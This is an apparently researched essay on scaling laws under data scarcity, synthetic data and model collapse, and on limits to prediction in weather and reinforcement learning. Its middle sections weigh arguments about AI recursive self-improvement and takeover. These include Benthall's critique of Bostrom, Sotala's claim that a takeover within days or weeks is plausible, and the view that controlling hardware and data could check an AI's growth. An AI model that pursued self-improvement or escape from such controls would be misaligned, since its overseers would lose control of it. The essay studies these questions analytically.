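Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss can go if compute is free and the text is not. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, as Bryant and Liu's law would predict. The team then increased the weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With the number of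 epochs and the learning rate tuned as well, the loss fell steadily with model size:

$$L = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

where $N$ is in billions of parameters. Lovelace's team found an effect in the same direction, with strong weight decay cutting their overfitting constant $P$ by about 70%. It also raised the loss of single-epoch runs, so it pays only when text is scarce.

Kim's team next trained several models separately, varying only their random starting point and the order of the data, and averaged their predictions. Such an ensemble of small models eventually beat any single large one. Drawing on earlier theory, the team suggests that each model learns only some of the useful features in the text, and that different models learn different ones. The table gives the estimated loss for each recipe as models, and then ensembles, grow without limit. The last column shows how much text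 the standard recipe would need to match that loss.

| Recipe | Lowest loss | Text needed by the standard recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with size and epochs tuned | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay, one model | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Strong weight decay, ensemble | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

The last two rows are extrapolations. Among the models the team actually trained, using the best single one was equivalent to having 2.09 times as much text, and using an ensemble of five was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much.

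The improvement is small for the compute it takes. For 200 million tokens, the Chinchilla rule would give a 10-million-parameter model trained for one epoch. The best single model was 140 times larger and trained for eight epochs, which took about 1,100 times the compute, and using an ensemble of five multiplies that again. However, a single model can retain most of an ensemble's advantage and take less compute to run. The team had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained one new model of that size on a mixture of this text and the original data. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

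The proportion of text saved seems to stay about the same as training sets grow. From 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, all three recipes improved with more text at nearly the same rate, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24. If that held at the frontier, a roughly fivefold saving would let the same text support about 27 times as much compute, because compute-optimal training needs text in proportion to the square root of compute. If compute grew fourfold a year, this would delay the shortage by about two and a half years. This is a long extrapolation, though, since Qwen3's training set was over 20,000 times larger than the largest one in these experiments.

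Other techniques help less. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) supplemented ordinary training by hiding random words in the input and training models to predict the next word. Added to strong weight decay, this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much text. They also found that a shortage of text hurts large models more than small ones. The Chinchilla formula can't represent this because it has separate terms for model size and data.

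### Text written by models

Developers can also use compute to have a model write more training text. The most common method is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites a web page as, say, an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers.

For *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), the same Stanford group had Llama 3.1 8B rephrase each document in its 200-million-token dataset up to 32 times. The best loss of a 300-million-parameter model fell from 3.55 to 3.41, equivalent to having 1.48 times as much text, and then levelled off. Joining all the versions of a document into one long document raised this figure to 1.64. Inserting explanations of how each part of the document leads to the next raised it to 1.80. But Llama had learned from far more than 200 million tokens, so some of the gain may come from its knowledge passing to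 the smaller model. The group argues that this doesn't explain all of the gain, but can't rule that out at this scale.

In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested rewriting without outside help. They trained a model on 5 billion tokens of web text, had it rewrite that text, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the original and rewritten text. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the new model beat the best model trained on the original text alone, no matter how many epochs that model was trained for. They calculate that rewriting a third of the training tokens with a model of the same size adds about 22% to the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the rewriter.

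A model can learn from its own rewriting of a text, even though rewriting adds no information about the world. A finite model trained in the usual way doesn't extract everything in its text, as the gains from weight decay and ensembles show, and training on the same material in other forms can extract more. Even plain imitation can help. In the 2025 experiments, a student trained on original text mixed with the output of one teacher of its own size did clearly better than the teacher. The theory that Kim's team cites treats this as a hidden ensemble of two models, since the student starts from different random weights than the teacher. If these gains come from extracting more of the original text, they must stop when nothing is left to extract.

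### Model collapse

The best-known warning about synthetic data is model collapse, the progressive decline of models that learn from the output of earlier models. The cause is statistical. Suppose a word makes up one word in a thousand, and a model learns word frequencies by counting a sample of 1,000 words. The sample has a 37% chance of missing the word. If it does, the model never writes the word, and neither does any later model that learns only from its output. *Context Collapse* (2026) divides the decline into early collapse, when rare things disappear, and late collapse, when the output becomes uniform and no longer resembles the original data.

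This happens when each generation's output replaces the data before it. For data with a bell-curve distribution, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a minimum expected error under full replacement that at first grows with the square of the number of generations. Keeping even 1% real data changes the result qualitatively. Tramel also cites experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues in which mixing in real data prevented collapse. The successful experiments with rewriting and self-imitation all kept the original text in the mixture.

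*Context Collapse* describes a harsher theoretical result, which it calls strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving with more data. Synthetic text differs systematically from the text that the model has to predict, and adding more of the same mixture won't remove the difference. A fixed share of synthetic text can therefore raise the lowest loss that the model can reach with more data. The same share can still lower the loss of a model that is well above that limit, so the result is consistent with the gains from rewriting.

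Roberts's law allows for this by making the irreducible loss depend on the share of rewritten text. In experiments with plentiful web text and an outside rewriter, the best share for predicting general text rose with compute but levelled off at 32%. For mathematics and code, the best share reached 100%, probably because the rewriter had trained on better mathematics and code than the web pages contained. Tramel reports a comparison of more than 1,000 models in which rephrased web pages did no harm, but newly invented textbook-style material was harmful when it made up a large part of the mixture.

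### What an outside test adds

Checking synthetic text before training on it can give a model new information. Suppose a model writes eight programs for a task, considers them equally likely to be right, and only one passes the tests. Training on all eight would only reinforce its existing guesses, but learning which one passed gives it three bits of information. Tramel points out that code suits this method well because a computer can run it.

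*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained only on the synthetic examples that passed a check did much better than models trained on the whole synthetic dataset, and in some settings better than models trained on the full set of human-written examples. The theory so far covers much simpler models. For linear regression, *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) proves that retraining on checked output can improve a model, depending on how much output there is, how strict the check is and whether it is biased. If the check regularly accepts a certain kind of mistake, the model will learn to make it.

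The source of the check also limits what the model can learn. A compiler or proof checker applies rules that people have already written down, so developers can use compute to produce useful training data for programming and mathematics as long as the model can find problems it sometimes solves. They can't use these tools to find out whether a drug works or what a customer wants. That requires new observations, for example from a clinical trial, which cheaper chips don't shorten much.

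## The argument that an agent cannot cheaply improve its own predictions

A program that tries to become smarter only by rewriting its own code can't pay for an experiment, as a developer can, when it needs facts that no text contains. Benthall used this limit in 2017 to argue against Bostrom's self-improving machine.

### From intelligence to prediction

Bostrom describes the growth of a machine's intelligence with one equation:

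$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is intelligence, $O$ is optimization power (the effort that goes into improving the system) and $R$ is recalcitrance. At first the effort comes from human developers. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, it comes mostly from the system itself, so each gain in intelligence increases the effort that goes into the next one. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to this chapter of his book, he concludes that the step from human-level to far superhuman intelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though he doesn't exclude decades.

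None of the three quantities has a unit. According to the LessWrong post *What is optimization power, formally?*, the book defines optimization power only through recalcitrance and the rate of change, which makes the equation close to a tautology.

Benthall gets around this by looking at prediction, which statisticians know how to measure. He proposes that becoming more intelligent in any domain, including that of improving one's own intelligence, partly means making better predictions in it. If prediction is hard enough to improve, no machine can set off an intelligence explosion on its own.

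### Four ways to predict better

Benthall models the predicting agent with Bayes' rule:

$$P(H|D) = \frac{P(D|H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

The agent starts with a prior probability $P(H)$ for each hypothesis $H$. When data $D$ arrive, it multiplies each prior by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a coin is either fair or biased to land heads 90% of the time, and the agent gives each possibility a prior of 0.5. After three heads in a row, the probability that the coin is biased rises to 0.85, and the agent predicts another head with a probability of 0.84. If the agent had started with a prior of 0.01 that the coin was biased, that probability would have risen to 0.06, and the agent would predict another head with a probability of 0.52.

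Benthall lists four things that such an agent could improve.

| Factor | Best possible | Recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the update | A perfect calculation | Infinite at the limit |
| Speed | As fast as the hardware allows | Infinite at the limit |
| Prior | The true prior | Infinite, because the agent cannot alter it |
| Data | No limit | Unknown |

Most real systems only approximate Bayes' rule, so they can get closer to it, but none can do better than an exact calculation. An agent can also try faster algorithms, but its chips limit how fast they can run. Benthall defines the prior as whatever bias the agent did not learn from data. An agent that changed its prior without evidence would be guessing, and any change based on evidence would count as learning.

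Data are different because the agent has to interact with the world to get them, and how hard that is depends on the world. More data can also make predictions worse if the sample is biased, even when the agent updates on it perfectly.

On these grounds, Benthall argues that algorithmic changes alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. He concedes that this is "not a decisive argument" against one, although he presents the paper as a refutation of Bostrom in its subtitle.

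### How fast recalcitrance would have to rise

A system can grow very quickly before it reaches a limit. Its speed depends on how recalcitrance changes as it grows, and one can work out that speed from Bostrom's equation.

Benthall first writes the effort as $O = \alpha I + \beta$, where $\alpha I$ is the system's own contribution and $\beta$ is outside help. If recalcitrance is a constant $k$, the solution is

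$$I(t) = \left(I_0 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)e^{\alpha t/k} - \frac{\beta}{\alpha}$$

where $I_0$ is the starting level. This is exponential growth, but it can be slow if $\alpha$ is small. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast.

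Benthall then lets recalcitrance rise in a straight line, just as effort does:

$$O = \alpha_o I + \beta_o, \qquad R = \alpha_r I + \beta_r$$

As $I$ grows, the constants $\beta_o$ and $\beta_r$ matter less, and the rate of growth, $O/R$, approaches $\alpha_o/\alpha_r$. Intelligence then rises by the same amount in every period, and Benthall says there would be no explosion.

He also says that the rate approaches this limit "from below", which is true only for some values of the parameters. The gap between the rate and its limit is

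$$\frac{dI}{dt} - \frac{\alpha_o}{\alpha_r} = \frac{\alpha_r\beta_o - \alpha_o\beta_r}{\alpha_r(\alpha_r I + \beta_r)}$$

This is negative only if $\beta_o/\beta_r$ is smaller than $\alpha_o/\alpha_r$. If $\alpha_o$, $\alpha_r$ and $\beta_r$ are all 1, the limit is 1. When outside help, $\beta_o$, is 0.5, the rate rises from 0.75 at $I = 1$ to 0.95 at $I = 9$. When $\beta_o$ is 4, the rate falls from 2.5 to 1.3 over the same range. The error does not undermine Benthall's conclusion, because a system that owes its early progress to outside developers would slow down towards the limit instead of speeding up.

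His claim that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance is also mistaken. *Superintelligence 6* lists several cases from the book, including better nutrition, genetic selection and, eventually, computer emulations of human brains. But the guide's outline of the argument for a fast takeoff includes the premise that recalcitrance won't grow much between the crossover and superintelligence. Benthall reasonably objects that a system would probably find the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each new one.

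A more general formula shows how much this matters. Suppose the system does all the work itself, so that $O = \alpha I$, and recalcitrance is $kI^q$. Writing $c$ for $\alpha/k$,

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = c\,I^{1-q} \quad \Rightarrow \quad I(t) = \left(I_0^{\,q} + q\,c\,t\right)^{1/q}$$

for any $q$ other than zero. When $q$ is zero, recalcitrance is constant and growth is exponential. For comparison, a system that faces a wall at a finite level $M$ might have a recalcitrance of $k/(1 - I/M)$, which becomes infinite at $M$. The table gives the time each system takes to multiply its starting intelligence. One unit of time is how long the system would take to double at its starting pace, or almost exactly that in the case of the wall.

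| Recalcitrance | Time to 10 times | Time to 100 times | Time to 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as $1/I$ ($q = -1$) | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Constant ($q = 0$) | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Rises as the square root of $I$ ($q = 0.5$) | 4.3 | 18 | 61 |
| Rises in proportion to $I$ ($q = 1$) | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| Rises as $I^2$ ($q = 2$) | 50 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| Wall at 1,000 times the start | 2.3 | 4.7 | Never |

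In the first row, a case that Bostrom also considers, intelligence becomes infinite after one unit of time. Growth speeds up when $q$ is below 1 and slows down when it is above 1. At exactly 1, which matches Benthall's straight line, growth continues forever at a constant rate, which isn't necessarily slow. If the unit of time were a week, intelligence would grow tenfold in about two months, though a thousandfold increase would take 19 years.

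Growth continues without limit for every finite $q$, because intelligence rises as $t^{1/q}$. It would continue even if recalcitrance rose exponentially. The time needed to reach any level $I^*$ is

$$T = \int_{I_0}^{I^*} \frac{R(I)}{O(I)}\,dI$$

and this is finite as long as recalcitrance stays finite all the way there. Only a wall at some finite level can stop growth altogether, and a distant wall has almost no effect on the early stages. In the table, the system with a wall takes only 2% longer than the exponential one to grow a hundredfold.

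Benthall posted his paper on LessWrong, where one commenter noted that mould in a fridge and a nuclear explosion both follow S-shaped curves that look exponential at first. Another pointed out that his argument works only if recalcitrance rises at least in proportion to intelligence in the range of interest, and that he had given little support for this.

The scaling laws provide a measured value of $q$ for one route to better prediction. If intelligence $I$ is defined as one divided by the reducible loss, and effort is measured in compute, then a compute exponent of one sixth means that the total compute needed grows as $I^6$. Each further unit of intelligence therefore takes an amount of compute proportional to $I^5$. If a system improved only by training with more compute, using the same methods, its recalcitrance would rise much more steeply than Benthall assumed.

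But $q$ depends on the choice of unit. If one unit of intelligence means one halving of the reducible loss, each unit takes 64 times as much compute as the last, and recalcitrance rises exponentially. A reader of *Superintelligence 6* raised the same difficulty, noting that a computer might count as twice as smart because it works out twice as many square roots per second, or as smarter by a fixed amount because it can predict the folding of a slightly longer protein. "Linear" and "exponential" growth in intelligence have no definite meaning until someone chooses a unit.

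### How far away the limits are

The first commenter on LessWrong addressed the weakest point in Benthall's case, accusing him of confusing the claim that self-improvement must eventually stop, which hardly anyone denies, with the claim that it won't happen. We can't infer recalcitrance near human level from a limit on accuracy or speed if that limit is far above human level. Another commenter noted that a human brain runs on about as much power as a light bulb and has to fit through the birth canal, yet evolution still produced the mathematician John von Neumann. A machine as smart as a thousand von Neumanns could probably obtain more power.

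Benthall's ideal of a perfect update is also harder to reach than his table suggests. An agent that considered every combination of 300 yes-or-no facts would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ hypotheses to update, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so real agents have to approximate. One LessWrong commenter argued that reasoning skill lies in this approximation, because if reasoning only meant applying Bayes' rule, people would differ only in their speed and their data. On this view, good reasoners stand out because they can judge how well a hypothesis fits the evidence when they have little data and little memory.

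Benthall compares accuracy and speed with separate ideals, but in practice one can be traded for the other. A better algorithm gets closer to the right answer with the same number of operations. Chinchilla, for example, used the same compute as Gopher but divided it better between model size and data. By the refitted law, this improved predictions about as much as doubling the compute would have, with no change to the chips. Benthall's claims about accuracy and speed are therefore true of an algorithm that can't be improved further, running on fixed hardware, but they don't establish how much today's algorithms can still improve.

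One commenter tried to estimate the total room for improvement. He counted about 30 levels on which an AI could improve itself, from hardware to learning methods to making copies, and assumed that each would plateau after a modest fivefold gain. If the gains multiply, the total is $5^{30}$, or about 10²¹. The multiplication is doubtful because an improvement on one level may use up the room for improvement on another. For example, a faster chip adds little to a faster algorithm if the program spends most of its time waiting for data.

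*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016), a preprint of a paper published in 2017, is a more careful attempt to compare humans with the limits of prediction. Kaj Sotala wrote it partly to answer critics who argue that the world's complexity limits prediction, and therefore intelligence. He agrees that the limits are real. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasts, for example, experts did no better over the long term than untrained newspaper readers. But Sotala sees no reason why the limits should happen to lie near human ability, which depends on such things as the brain's energy supply and the speed of signals in neurons.

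Sotala's best evidence comes from a later forecasting contest that Tetlock ran. Its most accurate participants, known as superforecasters, did better than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information. The contest measured accuracy with the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5. In the first year, the superforecasters scored 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the other participants. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. By the end of the second year, their score was 0.07, though scores are harder to compare across years because they depend on the questions asked.

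Most superforecasters had no special expertise in the subjects they forecast, and some spent only a few hours a day on it. This suggests that many people could predict noticeably better without new hardware or secret data. Sotala expects machines to go further because working memory seems to limit people to mental simulations with about three causal factors and six steps, while computer models can have thousands of variables. He admits that combining many kinds of knowledge in one flexible simulation would probably take far more memory and computing power than the models of his day used.

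The contest is good evidence that it is possible to predict better than ordinary human forecasters do, but it is little evidence of what resources a machine would need to do so. Sotala says he found no practical lower bound on how long an AI would need to become superhuman, and concludes that a takeover within days or weeks remains plausible. The absence of a proven minimum is weak support for such a short time. Sotala dropped that timescale from the abstract of the revised manuscript, but kept the conclusion that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence. In the same manuscript, he defined intelligence as the ability to learn, from as few observations as possible, which actions will bring the most reward. This is close to Benthall's premise that intelligence depends on prediction, so the two disagree mainly about how much a predictor can improve.

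### What a poor prior costs

Benthall gives the prior infinite recalcitrance. But an agent may not need to change its prior, because there is a mathematical limit on how much a poor prior can harm its predictions.

Suppose an agent predicts with a weighted average of all its hypotheses, and the true one, $\mu$, has a prior weight of $w$. The average $\xi$ includes the true hypothesis with that weight, so for any sequence of observations $x$

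$$\xi(x) \geq w\,\mu(x) \quad \Rightarrow \quad -\ln \xi(x) \leq -\ln \mu(x) + \ln\frac{1}{w}$$

The agent's total loss, the left side of the second inequality, can exceed the loss of somebody who knew the truth from the start by at most $\ln(1/w)$, however long the sequence. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* states this bound for any class of hypotheses that contains the true one.

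For the agent that gave the biased coin a prior of 0.01, the limit is 4.6 nats over all the tosses it will ever see, or less than 0.005 nats per toss over 1,000 tosses. If the coin really is biased, each toss raises the log odds of bias by an average of 0.368, and the agent considers both hypotheses about equally likely after 12 or 13 tosses. The exception is an agent that gives the truth a prior of zero, because no evidence can raise that probability.

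In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that avoids this problem by including every pattern a computer could produce. Each pattern gets a weight of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Simple patterns therefore start with much more weight than complicated ones. For a sequence without any randomness, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the resulting bound:

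$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \left|1 - M(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right| \leq K \ln 2$$

Here $M(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gave to the symbol that came next, and the sum is the total amount by which these probabilities fell short of 1. If a program of 1,000 bits generates the sequence, this total is at most 693, even over infinitely many predictions. In 1978 Solomonoff extended the result to sequences that are partly random, as long as a computer could calculate their probabilities. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* states that, for these sequences, the complexity of the true distribution limits the total squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities.

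With enough data, one fixed prior is good enough for any computable world, so it hardly matters that the agent can't improve it. It can matter a lot when data is limited. If describing the regularities of human text took as many bits as Chinchilla's parameters occupy, about 1.1 × 10¹², the bound would allow 7.8 × 10¹¹ nats of excess loss. That is more than half a nat for each of the 1.4 trillion tokens in Chinchilla's training data. A predictor that started with a better prior could avoid much of that loss.

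An agent can learn better priors, because what it learns from one body of data serves as its prior for the next. Language models do this on a large scale in pretraining. A LessWrong commenter made this reply to Benthall without citing any study, but the experiments on molecules, in which built-in rotational symmetry nearly tripled the compute exponent, support it. The researchers added the symmetry by hand because they knew the physics. An agent that had learned the same physics could make the same change to its own design.

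Benthall could answer that such an agent is using data and that its original prior hasn't changed. That is correct by his definition, but then the prior is infinitely recalcitrant only because of how he defines it. An agent can still approach each new problem with better expectations than it had for the last.

### Strong predictors cannot be simple

Solomonoff's predictor can't run on any computer because its weights depend on which programs would generate a given sequence, and no algorithm can work that out in every case. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved that no simple program can come close to this predictor.

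His proof begins with any program $p$ that predicts the next bit of a sequence. Run $p$, write down the opposite of its prediction, and repeat. The result is a sequence that $p$ gets wrong at every step. The program that writes this sequence consists of $p$ and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than $p$ itself. Now suppose $p$ can eventually learn every sequence with a complexity of up to $n$. Its own contrary sequence can't be one of them, so that sequence must have a complexity above $n$, and therefore

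$$K(p) \geq n - \text{constant}$$

A predictor that can learn everything up to a high level of complexity must itself be about that complex. Legg also showed that some predictors can do this while being only slightly more complex than the minimum.

Legg's theorem can strengthen Benthall's case. If a program with no input writes its own successor, anyone could reproduce the successor from the original program and the number of the step at which it finished writing. The successor's complexity can therefore exceed the original's by little more than the number of bits in that step number, which is fewer than 100 even after 10¹⁸ steps. The theorem then implies that a program of a million bits could never, in any feasible time, turn itself into one that learns every sequence with a complexity of two million, unless input from outside supplied the extra complexity.

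This limit hardly matters in practice, because Legg also showed that a single short program can learn every sequence whose $n$th bit takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute for all sufficiently large $n$. The program runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps and predicts with the first one that matches the sequence so far. The sequences that require a complex predictor are so slow to compute that nobody could generate them.

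But that short program is also far too slow to use. After only 100 bits of a sequence, it would need about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to make its next prediction. For any pattern an agent is likely to meet, the difficulty is finding it with a feasible amount of computation. Benthall's critics said he had left out this kind of skill.

Legg's last theorem shows that for any consistent system of mathematics, there is a level of complexity beyond which the system can't prove that any particular predictor learns everything up to that level. He estimates the threshold at around 1,000 bits, and concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. An agent redesigning itself also couldn't prove that its new version was a better predictor in general, so it would have to test it on data. The data needn't be new, however. Kaplan's team compared all their models on the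 same text, which they had held back from training.

### What an agent has to get from outside

The claim about data is the strongest part of the argument. An agent can't work out the result of an unpredictable event by thinking harder about observations that don't bear on it, and a model's own synthetic text adds no facts about the world unless something outside the model checks it. Some of Benthall's critics accepted part of this. One agreed that strictly limiting an AI's access to data would probably slow an intelligence explosion. Another suggested that data explain why humans are so much more capable than chimpanzees despite similar brains, because people can learn from what their contemporaries and ancestors found out.

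The main reply was that data are plentiful, since a machine with internet access would have far more material than it could process in any reasonable time. Sotala adds that much of this material can provide feedback. Chess students improve by guessing a grandmaster's next move in a published game, then checking it, and they spend more time on this than on playing opponents. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned Go from records of human games and from playing against itself. Similarly, an AI could test its predictions of human behaviour on recorded conversations. Sotala thinks an AI could master mathematics and software security with little contact with the outside world, but that physics would probably require new experiments.

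A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* had already raised a good objection to this, asking why a machine that could read so fast wouldn't have read most of the internet on its way to human-level intelligence. Language models have developed in much this way. Qwen3's training set alone was at least a quarter the size of Epoch's estimate of the distinct public text worth using. There is no longer a huge amount of unread text that could suddenly make such a model much smarter.

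An agent could still gain a lot from old data by improving how it learns, as the experiments with a fixed dataset showed. But those gains required far more compute, which again has to come from outside the agent.

Benthall's only claim about the difficulty of getting more chips and observations is that recalcitrance would rise if the search for them became more expensive as the agent improved. But a more intelligent agent might also be better at earning money, designing chips or choosing experiments, which could lower recalcitrance. His analysis of Bayes' rule doesn't show which effect is larger.

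Benthall still concludes that regulators who control computing hardware and data storage may have more influence over the future of AI than the people who design algorithms. One commenter took this as a sign that Benthall knew he hadn't refuted Bostrom. Another doubted that such controls could work, since the same equipment runs online games and corporate IT departments, and no single country controls the supply of powerful computers.

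## Predicting the physical and social world

An agent that gets its data from the outside world has to predict weather, machines and people as well as text. The curves measured so far for accuracy against compute and data come mostly from text, though other kinds of data produce similar ones. But an agent also needs to predict events days or months ahead, and each additional day can require several times the resources of the day before.

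### Agents and world models

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, and reward generally doesn't follow a power law. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), Hilton, Tang and Schulman therefore converted each reward into the minimum compute needed to train a model in the same family to earn it. This "intrinsic performance" rose as a power law in both model size and the number of interactions with the environment. The conversion helps developers choose a model's size. But because it measures performance in units of compute, the law doesn't by itself show how much more compute the next point of reward will take.

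In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found scaling laws for two games, Starpilot and Craftax, that accurately predicted the results and best settings of runs with up to 100 times more compute. They scored agents by average reward and by a variant of the Elo ratings used in chess.

Agents can also learn from recordings, which makes the problem much more like language modelling. Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, used 8.6 years of recorded play from *Bleeding Edge*, an online combat game for teams of four. Some of their networks were world models, which predict the next image from earlier images and the player's actions. Others learned behaviour cloning, which means predicting what the player will do next. The best model size grew with compute $C$ at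 quite different rates:

| Task | Form in which the model receives each image | Best model size grows as |
|---|---|---|
| World model | 256 tokens | $C^{0.49}$ |
| World model | 540 tokens | $C^{0.62}$ |
| Behaviour cloning | 540 tokens | $C^{0.32}$ |
| Behaviour cloning | One list of numbers | $C^{0.66}$ |

The first row nearly matches Chinchilla's rule. These exponents describe how to split a compute budget, not how fast the loss falls. They are rough, since a different fitting method changed one from 0.62 to 0.78 and another from 0.66 to 0.47.

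The value in the third row may be low because the training signal is sparse and vague. Each step of the recording takes up 556 tokens, of which only 16 are actions, so a behaviour-cloning model gets a training signal from 3% of its input. A player might also make the same move to chase an enemy or to escape one. Pearce's team reproduced both conditions in small models trained on Shakespeare's text by scoring only the last of every 16 characters and sorting the possible answers into two classes. The exponent fell from 0.63 to 0.15. The best split therefore depends heavily on how a developer sets up the prediction problem, even when the game or text stays the same.

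Extrapolation worked about as well as it does for text. A world model with 894 million parameters, trained with ten times the compute of the runs used to fit the curve, came close to its predicted loss. The team found the same kind of curves in 14 days of recordings of people operating a robot arm.

Weather models run into a shortage of data much sooner. Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, trained networks to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead from hourly records for 1979 to 2016. As training compute $C$ rose from 6 × 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the loss fell steadily, and the best model size grew as $C^{0.58}$ and the best number of training examples as $C^{0.43}$. The team then trained two larger models with 5 and 37.5 times the highest compute budget in the fit, and both had a higher loss than predicted.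 Overfitting is the most likely cause, as the larger model went through the records about 14 times. It would have needed about 530 years of hourly records to avoid repeating data.

### Chaos and the forecast horizon

All these losses are for the next step. To look further ahead, a model feeds its own prediction back in as input and repeats, and any error in the first step carries over into the rest. In a chaotic system, such errors grow exponentially:

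$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the error at the start and $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. If a forecast is useful until its error reaches some tolerated size $\Delta$, it is useful for a time

$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}\right)$$

Suppose errors double every two days, so that $\lambda$ is 0.35 per day. If the starting state is measured a thousand times more precisely, the error must double about ten more times before it reaches $\Delta$, which extends the forecast by 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days.

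These are logarithmic returns. If precision improves with the square root of the number of measurements, as in the Monte Carlo method, each extra day of forecast in this example requires doubling the number of measurements.

The one scaling study of long weather forecasts supports the same conclusion. *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang, 2026) tested the same kind of models as Subramanian's team on forecasts up to ten days ahead. The exponent relating error to training compute, fitted separately at each range, was steepest for the shortest forecasts and moved towards zero as the range grew, so extra compute reduced error much less by the tenth day. Chaos is probably not the whole reason, because the models had trained only on single six-hour steps. Training on longer sequences might restore some of the lost benefit.

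### A limit that better measurement may not move

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that some fluids can be predicted only up to a fixed time ahead, however small the measurement error. Within that time, two states that differ by a tiny error would become as different as two states picked at random. The formula suggests instead that better measurements can extend a forecast as far as desired, though slowly.

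Small weather features change faster than large ones, so errors in them grow faster. According to *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026), errors doubled in about five days in simulations of the large-scale circulation, but they double in a few minutes for something the size of a thunderstorm. Finer measurements remove the errors in large features but leave errors in smaller ones, which spread to larger scales sooner.

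The geometric series in Tim Palmer's *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* shows how this leads to a limit. In the kind of turbulence Lorenz considered, the time an error takes to spread to features twice as large shrinks by a factor of $2^{-2/3}$, or 0.63, with each halving of scale. Suppose the last of these steps, up to the size that matters, takes five days. The total time is then at most

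$$5\,(1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + \dots) = \frac{5}{1 - 0.63} \approx 13.5 \text{ days}$$

A forecast lasts 12.2 days if errors start at 1/32 of the scale being forecast, and 13.4 days if they start at 1/1,024. Observing the atmosphere 32 times more finely would therefore extend the forecast by little more than a day, and even finer observations could add no more than another few hours.

Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* how both formulas can be right. The exponential law holds only while errors are smaller than the smallest eddies in the flow, and in air it is useless for forecasting. They estimate that, with a wind of 10 metres a second and turbulence a kilometre across, keeping errors that small for 100 seconds would require dividing the initial error by a number with over 13,000 digits. Weather forecasters work with far larger errors, whose growth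 rate depends on their size.

It is less certain whether the real atmosphere has Lorenz's limit, and where that limit lies. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* notes that his theory is widely accepted but the model behind it is less so, mainly because he based it on equations for two-dimensional flow. The familiar two-week limit comes from a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early simulation in which errors doubled in five days. In more recent simulations, the limit is about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 days in the tropics.

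These later estimates appear in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025), whose own experiment seems to go well past them. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting state given to GraphCast, a weather network from Google DeepMind, until its forecast matched the weather that followed. The average error at ten days fell by 86%, and in a subset with longer adjustments, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days.

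But the team already knew the outcome. The experiment shows that such starting states exist for GraphCast, but it doesn't show whether anyone could find one in time to issue a forecast. The adjustments may also have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When the team gave the same starting states to another network, Pangu-Weather, its forecasts improved by at most 21%, on the fourth day. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted the network instead, which helped about as much. Accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved both networks' forecasts narrowed the gap between the two networks' gains from 64% to 10%.

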